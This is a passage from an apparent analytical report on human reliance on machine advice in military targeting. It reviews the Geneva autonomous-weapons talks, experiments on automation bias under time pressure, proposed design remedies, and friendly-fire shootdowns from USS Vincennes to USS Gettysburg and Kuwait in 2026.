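Orders about other matters can also discourage caution. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo deals mainly with slow approvals for buying and fielding such weapons, and it does not change the law of war. But these records will only show how often caution delayed a defence, which leaves out the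 mistakes it prevented.

### The talks in Geneva

In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The convention restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

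The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They can now begin drafting, but they did not decide whether the result will be legally binding. The talks will run until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

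Stanciuc attributes the outcome to Russia. Løvold and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States. The Science Diplomat reported in November that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

The drafters have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If they define it by whether a person approves each attack, their rules will cover Phalanx in automatic mode but not a headquarters where officers approve targets in 20 seconds. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, includes "AI in the targeting cycle" in her description of autonomous weapons technology.

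## Experiments on trust in machine advice

Whether a 20-second approval is a real decision depends partly on what people do with advice they have little time to check. Critics assume that people accept it. Psychologists have tested that assumption on civilians for years, and several teams have recently tested it on cadets, pilots and serving soldiers. People short of time usually rely on software more, though far from completely. In some of the military experiments, participants ignored it or trusted it less than they trusted other people.

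### When accepting advice is a mistake

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by firing on an airliner because the display labels it hostile. In an error of omission, the operator overlooks a threat, such as a missile, because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice, is the opposite fault.

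Accepting advice unchecked can also be the right policy. Suppose an operator working alone is right 70% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and the operator can't tell which cases the software gets wrong. He will make 30 errors in 100 cases if he ignores the software and 10 if he always follows it. An experimenter who counted only those 10 errors would call him biased, although his reliance was justified. Always following the quiet-day detector described earlier would be disastrous, because only 16% of its alerts were right.

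An experiment can separate these cases only if it includes a known right answer, some wrong advice, and some threats that the software fails to report, and few experiments include all three.

### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians. The cadets took the test in May 2025. The civilians had taken it in 2022 as part of a sample of 9,000 people in nine countries. The researchers used only those in the sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

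Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised five times with feedback and then identified ten aircraft, five of them harder than the rest. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. They also read that the adviser either had been tested extensively or was still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. The experiment therefore shows how people react to advice labelled as AI, but does not distinguish between systems that use written rules and those that use learned models.

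Kahn and colleagues measured errors in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%.

The denominators make wrong advice look less persuasive than it was, because they appear to include every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. With 236 cadets, five rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 such trials, close to the 516 reported. The paper describes them as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but random advice would produce only half as many of those. The researchers therefore also analysed the 870 trials with wrong AI advice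 separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

The 45% figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. The researchers counted correct advice as rejected whenever a participant did not switch, which seems to include people whose first answer was right and already matched the advice. The practice scores allow a rough adjustment. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials would have come with correct advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so if they did equally well under time pressure, their first answer was wrong in only about 59 of those trials. They switched to the right answer in about 29. The civilians scored 52% in practice, little better than guessing, and by the same method they corrected only about a fifth of their mistakes when the advice was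 right. On this estimate, the cadets were better than the civilians at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice, a difference that the published figures do not show.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they read that it was still being tested (4.6%). The description of testing barely affected the civilians, and neither group cared much whether the adviser was a machine or a person. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets had read, but the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other. An army that overstated how well it had tested its software could mislead the same cadets.

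The experiment could not measure omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It also does not show why the cadets did better. They had volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and they differed from the civilians in nationality and test year as well as in training. Knowledge of AI had no significant effect once the researchers adjusted for the other differences, so lessons about AI are not an obvious explanation.

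The study also provides little evidence about the effects of time pressure, because every participant had a time limit and the paper does not compare the 7-second rounds with the 10-second ones.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, came closer to real targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of an AI decision support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's web page for the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a survey in which participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either AI or human analysts.

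*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky, a law lecturer, ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

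This is the largest military study of the question, and its participants had a realistic interface in front of them. But it compares trust in two sources, and people can trust one source less than another and still trust both too much. If participants had approved 80% of the strikes that officers proposed and 70% of those the software proposed, the difference would count as aversion, yet they might have approved seven out of ten machine proposals without a real check. (These percentages are invented.)

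The decision to approve or refuse a proposed strike also has no set correct answer, so when a participant refuses one that would kill many civilians, the refusal may be good judgement rather than a bias against algorithms. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine because it is a machine, but weaker evidence that they would notice when the machine was wrong. Shereshevsky also warns against reading too much into a single study.

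### Labels and boxes on the screen

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and other Australian researchers tested the effect of wrong advice in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They asked 81 trainee officers to play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided in each whether to shoot a stranger, who carried, for example, a rifle or a camera. Some clips had labels that imitated those of an image-recognition model, and some of the labels were wrong.

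The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. Participants seem to have relied on what they could see. The researchers had warned them that labels could be inaccurate, and the object was visible in most clips. A study of 81 people could also miss a modest effect. A gunner who can see a rifle for himself has little need of a label, so the result may not apply to an analyst looking at a blurred shape from 5,000 metres up.

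*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), describes an older US Air Force experiment that used images that were much harder to read. Twelve observers viewed 360 radar images, each containing a Scud missile launcher and two other vehicles. In half of the images, cueing software had drawn four boxes around possible targets. The boxes made observers more confident, but no faster and no more accurate overall.

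When all four boxes were false alarms, the observers did worse than with no boxes. Those images also contained a launcher that the software had missed, and the observers found it harder to see, so this result adds to the little evidence on omission. However, there were only 12 observers, and they never had to decide that no launcher was present, because every image contained one.

See and colleagues also describe a 1986 study that measured how false cues affected operators' use of radar images. Operators designated the right target 67% of the time without help. With software that produced no false alarms, the figure rose to 93%. It was 90% with one false alarm per image, but only 67% with three.

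### Experiments that vary the time

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of software, and varied both the time available and the software's reliability. Participants with less time depended on the software more, which improved their results when the software was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

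*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, a follow-up to this work, reports that people with enough time tended to ignore the advice of a highly reliable aid (algorithm aversion) and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did at least as well as the aid.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) published more detailed figures in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 online volunteers pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both pictures showed the same person. After answering, the volunteers saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

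| Viewing time | Answers changed after the advice | Final accuracy | Relative fall in accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 14.8% | 79.8% | 31% |
| 5 seconds | 17.0% | 79.3% | 45% |
| 2 seconds | 17.7% | 77.6% | 44% |

Volunteers with less time changed their answers more often. Wrong advice also seemed to mislead volunteers more when they had 2 or 5 seconds to look than when they had 10, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to settle whether people accept more machine errors when rushed.

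The volunteers' larger problem was rejecting good advice. They averaged 78.9% after seeing the system's verdicts, or about 21 mistakes in 100 pairs, whereas the system alone would have made eight. When the system was wrong, volunteers who had called their first answer a guess changed it 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been definite. This suggests that haste could increase reliance on the system, because a shorter look leaves people less sure of what they saw. But Hua and colleagues limited only the viewing time and let volunteers think about their answer for as long as they liked, whereas a ship's captain has limited time to decide.

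Other experiments limited the time for the decision itself. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject software's choice of an uncrewed vehicle for a mission. With 12 seconds, they were worse at judging when to accept the advice, and they felt busier.

Machine advice can mislead experts too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with advice from AI. Half of the images had a time limit. The advice made the experts more accurate on the whole, but about 7% of the time it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

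The experts gave the advice only slightly more weight under a time limit. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer) rose from 0.49 without a time limit to 0.55 with one. If an expert estimated 40% and the AI estimated 60%, this increase would move the expert's final answer from about 50% to 51%.

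Not all studies find that time pressure increases reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed. They cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), from Rice's line of research, as evidence that it does, and another study in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found no significant increase in over-reliance under time pressure when people saw the AI's answer before giving their own.

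That paper also reports that people who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after the pressure had gone. The researchers therefore had to run a second experiment in which each person worked under only one condition. If soldiers do the same, they could carry habits formed while shooting down missiles into headquarters decisions for which they have an hour.

Time pressure can also make people less accurate without changing how much they trust the machine. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high time pressure, mainly because people missed more targets. Averaged over both levels of time pressure, people were slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%).

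None of these participants was doing a military job. The nearest military equivalent is a US Army simulator study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). Seventeen aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, handled four tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. They could hand any task to automation, and they received a prompt to do so when their performance slipped. They were more likely to accept the prompt when they felt busier. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable.

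How much the aviators said they trusted the automation did not predict how much they used it. This is a reason to be careful with opinion surveys such as Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, in which US officers were sceptical about working with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy. Officers who express scepticism in a survey may still accept a machine's advice when they are busy.

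The aviators in the simulator were busy, which is different from having a deadline, and the prompts appeared just when they were already struggling. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied deadlines in a military simulation in which a planner matches missiles to missions. But they tightened the timing towards the end of the simulation, when practice and tiredness could also have affected the results. No published study appears to have given military personnel both right and wrong machine advice and varied only the time they had to judge it.

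There is decent evidence that people usually give a machine's output more weight when they have less time, and that this does harm when the machine is unreliable. The critics' premise that people short of time accept output unchecked is too strong as a general rule. How much time pressure would increase trained soldiers' reliance on the machine is still unknown.

### What a short test leaves out

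The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and included ten scored decisions. The headquarters in the earlier example had 64 targets to check in a day. By the fiftieth, an analyst may be tired and no longer expect to find anything wrong. The experiments provide almost no evidence about the effects of this kind of repetition.

The experiments also leave out rank. No senior officer was waiting for the cadets' answers, and slow answers did not affect anyone's promotion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an army's procedures could require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. A test of individuals would not find the resulting errors, because they would come from the procedures and not from anyone's psychology. Dobos and colleagues add that people may be tempted to follow a machine because it can share the blame if the decision turns out badly, a temptation survey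 participants don't face because they won't be blamed for their answers.

The most serious gap may be the lack of evidence about rare errors. The advice at West Point was wrong about half of the time, often enough to make people suspicious. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people accept significantly more wrong advice from consistently accurate software than from software whose accuracy varies. The 8.3% figure could therefore be much too low for a good system that fails once a week.

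An accurate system would still lead to fewer mistakes in total. If advice is wrong in 50 of 100 cases and people follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time, they will make about four mistakes. If it is wrong in only one case and they always follow it, they will make one. The danger is that a commander may count on reviewers to catch the remaining errors, when human approval adds almost nothing to a very accurate system.

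Some conditions missing from the laboratory could make people less likely to accept a machine's advice. Real consequences could make them more careful, or stress could make them reject good data, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988. But repetition, rank and the rarity of errors all seem likely to increase acceptance, which is a reason to treat the reassuring military results as a best case. The reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza describe a setting much closer to those last three conditions than to a survey.

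### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explaining recommendations is the most popular remedy, and the evidence for it is fairly good when people have time to read the explanations. In the Israeli experiments, added detail removed the preference for human sources, and according to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. Such detail makes people more willing to accept the software's proposals, which helps only if the proposals are good. The study of uncrewed vehicles is more useful here because it scored whether people were right to accept the advice. Making the software more transparent improved their decisions but did not remove the harm from the shorter deadline. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

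The evidence for displaying uncertainty is weaker. The cadets responded to a description of how well the adviser had been tested, so people can use such information. But its value depends on its accuracy, and the Air Force's targeting system was "confidently wrong". Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, suggests hiding the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, so that a high score doesn't replace the analyst's own thinking. This fits psychological research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts nearly as much as their own first estimate, and that time pressure increased the AI's influence.

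A stricter version makes people give their own answer before they see any advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, people took longer when they answered first than when they saw the advice first, but they over-relied on the AI less often than when the researchers mixed the two orders. The West Point and face-matching experiments also asked for an answer first. Many military displays show the machine's suggestion first, so their users may accept more errors than the cadets did.

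Forced verification goes further by requiring people to look at independent evidence before approval. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that designs promoting independent checking work best against automation bias. These designs also take the most time. A ship's crew with 12 seconds cannot consult a second source, unlike staff who plan a strike a day ahead.

Training probably helps, though the West Point results can't prove it. The pathologists with more professional experience relied on the AI less. But the Australian experiment suggests that a general warning that the software makes mistakes may teach people to ignore it altogether. The aviators who used 70% and 90% reliable automation equally may not have noticed the difference in five-minute trials. Unlike a general warning, practice with planted errors and feedback afterwards would teach operators where a particular system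 fails.

Engineers can also reduce the number of bad suggestions. In the 1986 radar experiment, cutting false alarms from three per image to one helped operators more than any layout or training change described here.

### When the display shows only one option

All of these remedies assume that the person has options to choose between. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that AI can remove that choice earlier. He imagines a targeting screen full of buildings and heat signatures while aircraft overhead have a few minutes of fuel left. The software highlights one building and drops the other candidates before the commander sees them, so the commander has nothing left to do but approve.

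Talbert calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the alternatives never reach the commander, so even an unbiased commander can't weigh them. The cadets' low error rate is not reassuring about this problem, because they had the aircraft in front of them and had already formed their own opinions.

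His own example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. Software monitoring hotel cameras failed to track a man who left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise. It ranked that camera below others where it had more confident matches. An analyst recognised the man by his uneven walk, but only after another sensor suggested that he had left and the analyst rewound the video. This resembles an error of omission, but the software had also moved the evidence out of view, which made the omission harder to notice.

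Human staffs have always filtered the options that reach a commander, and no commander could consider every building in a city. But a commander can ask an officer what was left out and why, and someone on the staff may argue for the rejected option. Software can record what it filtered out, but someone has to ask for the record.

Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to state when software must show rival explanations, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty. He would also have one person find a target and another approve the attack, and require the approver to write one sentence on why the target meets the criteria now. He thinks questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. He admits that these steps take time and staff, that they may be impractical in missile defence, and that approvers under pressure could come to write their reasons as a formality.

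The argument is logical, but it rests on one exercise and press accounts, and none of the experiments described here has tested it. A test would be simple to design. Researchers could give two groups of officers the same evidence, show one group only the software's top choice and the other its top three, and make the top choice wrong in some cases. They could also vary the deadline.

Staff planning a strike have time to compare more options, but the ship's crew does not. A longer list also does not guarantee a real choice, since people using the DASH tools that produced hundreds of solutions still had to depend on the software's ranking. A few substantially different options would probably serve a commander better, provided they include the option not to strike.

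## Aircraft shot down by mistake

An air defence crew can always choose not to fire, but it may have only seconds to decide. In the cases below, air defenders shot down two airliners and several friendly jets, killing 469 people. The warships and missile batteries involved all used systems that follow written rules, so these cases are weak evidence about learned models, but better evidence of how people respond to a machine's report when they think a missile may be coming.

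### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the fighting, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a routine trip to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser's missiles hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

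The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used data tapes from Vincennes's Aegis system to reconstruct the flight second by second. Aegis detected the airliner 87 kilometres away, just after take-off. The aircraft stayed in its air corridor and climbed steadily, reaching almost 13,000 feet by the time Vincennes fired its missiles. The only IFF code Aegis recorded from it was the kind airliners use.

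The crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The mistake began at a separate IFF panel, where an operator briefly saw a code that intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s. The panel did not follow aircraft automatically, and the operator had first pointed it at the airport, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The tracking data were correct, but after the operator announced an F-14, another sailor added that wrong label to one of the large displays used by the captain and his senior officers.

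In the last half minute before the decision to fire, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was losing altitude. His own console would have shown it climbing past 11,000 feet, and the inquiry never fully explained the error. One suggested explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who already expects an attack rejects data that do not fit. The equipment made the error harder to notice because the large displays could not show altitude in real time. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

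*The Vicennes incident*, a later study, examines a mix-up of track numbers as another possible cause. Aegis first reported the airliner over the data link as track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship had given the airliner. Within minutes, a British warship was using 4474 for a friendly jet about 200 kilometres from Vincennes. Anyone who called up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's data. Two of the crew later recalled a speed of about 450 knots, which is closer to the jet's 448 than the airliner's 380. But the tapes show one operator calling up the old number for only five seconds, and at that moment the jet was higher than the airliner, so the mix-up does not easily explain the reports of a descent.

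Captain Will Rogers heard about the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire. He had planned to shoot when it was 37 kilometres away but held back because his ship had detected no fighter radar. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within about 19 kilometres. It would have been overhead a minute and a half later. Waiting would have shown whether it was an airliner, which would have flown past, but would also have given a real attacker time to strike. Checking the altitude would have taken a second or two, but Crist wrote that the officer advising Rogers did not look at the figure on the console in front of him.

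Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted it. He argued that the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label. Local directives required crews to label every track from Iran roughly that way, and Crist ordered a correction. If Crowe was right, better data would have helped only if it had proved the aircraft harmless.

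The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and correctly judged it non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. However, the airliner was not heading for Sides, and Sides was not in a gunfight. On Vincennes, one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. A sailor checked the flight schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the control room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the flight was late, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

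After the attack, Crowe repeated the crew's version to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* records that he initially said the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's report contradicted him on both points.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

In the Patriot cases, the software itself was wrong. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software's rules had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's operators thought it was aimed at them.

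A British board of inquiry found that the rules for this class of missile were too broad. The Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF query, probably because its transponder had failed without the pilots knowing. The battery had not loaded the codes for a backup IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit, so it also had incomplete information about the air traffic around it.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short delay might therefore have saved the jet even if nobody had questioned the computer's classification. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

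On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the Army had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. Then the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because of interference between Patriot radars. An officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were. On this account, the order was meant as preparation, and nobody made a separate decision to shoot. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to compare the track with another radar's picture or to check the settings.

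### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence units prepared for American retaliation. Iran did not close its airspace. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran at 6:12 a.m., about an hour late. Within minutes, an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at it from a Tor, a Russian-made mobile air defence system. All 176 people on board died.

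Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, which left its radar picture rotated by more than 100 degrees. The distances on the screen were still correct. The airliner was approaching the launcher from the airport to the south-east, but on the screen it seemed to be coming from the south-west, as a cruise missile might.

The operator reported the object, but his message never reached the coordination centre. He fired without receiving an answer, against his instructions. About 45 seconds passed between detection and the first launch, and a senior Iranian commander said the operator had only ten seconds to decide.

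A few more minutes would probably have saved the airliner, because it would have flown past without attacking or the operator might have got through to the centre. To find the fault, the operator needed to compare the screen with something whose position he knew, such as another airliner or the airport. Watching the same track for longer would not have exposed the fault, because the track moved just as that of a real object coming from the south-west would. This account comes mainly from Iran, which denied responsibility for three days. Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, criticised the investigation as incomplete.

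### USS Gettysburg

In the best-documented recent case, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from the aircraft carrier it was protecting, USS Harry S. Truman, and narrowly missed another. This happened in December 2024 in the Red Sea, where the Houthis were attacking ships and Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier and its escorts. Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, was one of the US Navy's most modern cruisers. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that it was the first of its class to go through a deep modernisation, which included its air defence systems. The Navy released a 152-page investigation a year after the shootdown.

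The cruiser and the carrier had little practice working together. A shortage of supply ships cut a ten-day joint exercise before the deployment to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning the air strikes that the carrier launched on the night of the accident.

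Two systems for identifying friendly aircraft, IFF and Link 16, were also unreliable. Link 16 is a radio network that ships and jets use to share tracks, and friendly aircraft broadcast their position and identity on it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a list of the IFF faults. The display sometimes showed old replies, did not show replies in a newer military mode, or failed to match replies to tracks in the network the ships use to pool their radar data. Because the faults were intermittent, they were harder to recognise than a complete breakdown.

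Marine Corps Times gives a timeline, in Greenwich Mean Time, for 21 December:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches jets to strike Yemen |
| 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some jets to defend the ships |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two returning jets |
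| From 11:25 p.m. | The staff learn of a possible mistake, but the officer in charge of their watch gives no order to stop for almost five minutes |

The watch that took over the cruiser's control room shortly before the launches did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). Because a helicopter was landing on the ship, the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until just before the engagements, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. The crew thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. Their displays labelled the two jets "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had just fired. A jet approaching a carrier to land flies low and towards the ships, as a cruise missile would.

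The unnoticed IFF fault made a missing reply weaker evidence that a track was a missile. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one in every 21 unidentified tracks near the ship is a missile, the rest are friendly jets, and missiles never reply. If working IFF gets a reply from 99% of friendly jets, a track that does not reply has about an 83% chance of being a missile. If faulty IFF gets a reply from only 70%, the chance is about 14%. A crew that did not know about the fault would be far too sure that a silent track was a missile.

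The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The second jet's crew stayed aboard and used their afterburners to speed away, and a missile passed about 30 metres behind them. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The carrier's staff could have intervened, but they were too slow. A military lawyer on the staff noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order after five minutes was too late for either jet. Even a prompt order could at best have stopped the second missile.

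Investigators concluded that crews across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Another minute could have been enough to call the carrier, which was expecting the jets. But the crew believed that every friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF was working, so they had no reason to call. Telling the new watch about the IFF fault when it took over might have helped more than extra time.

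Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial essay, claims that one operator on Gettysburg did identify the jet from its radar emissions. He apparently reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. If that is true, the correct identification was in the ship's computer before the ship fired, but the captain never received it.

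Accounts differ on how much to blame the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up when they see a mistake) and cohesion across the group. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also describes the identification friend or foe (IFF) malfunction. TWZ reports that Navy officials told reporters the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. These accounts are compatible if "mechanical" excludes software. The faults made the jets appear as unknown aircraft, which the crew then treated as hostile.

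The Navy had known about some of these weaknesses since early in the deployment, when it found "significant degradation" in the system that lets Gettysburg exchange data with other units, Business Insider reports. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the ship's equipment and its crews' limited proficiency.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

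At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, on the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks.

The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the F-15Es soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). If so, automated identification may have played little part. Some early commentary had blamed software. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* drew its lesson about AI when the investigation had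 barely begun.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot said that a pilot normally queries another aircraft's transponder and, without a friendly reply, flies closer to identify it by eye. The magazine could not establish whether the F-15s' transponders were on, but the former pilot said that even if they were not, attacking jets that showed no hostile intent would have been unjustified. He also thought the F-15s were hit from behind, probably with heat-seeking missiles. The attacker may therefore have been close enough to identify them by eye, but how long he had to decide and what his instruments showed remain unknown.

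In June, Iranian pilots said that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait from very low altitude and that the confusion had led a Kuwaiti pilot to shoot at the F-15s (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). Iran has an obvious interest in that story, and Binnie notes that the claim of a single Kuwaiti attacker also remained uncorroborated. In September, the Congressional Research Service listed the jets as losses to friendly fire (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). The US military does not appear to have published final findings on the cause.

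A similar case occurred later in the war. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what CENTCOM's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot survived. Iranian drones and missiles had again threatened the area beforehand, but investigators have not yet said how the other crew came to target the F-16.

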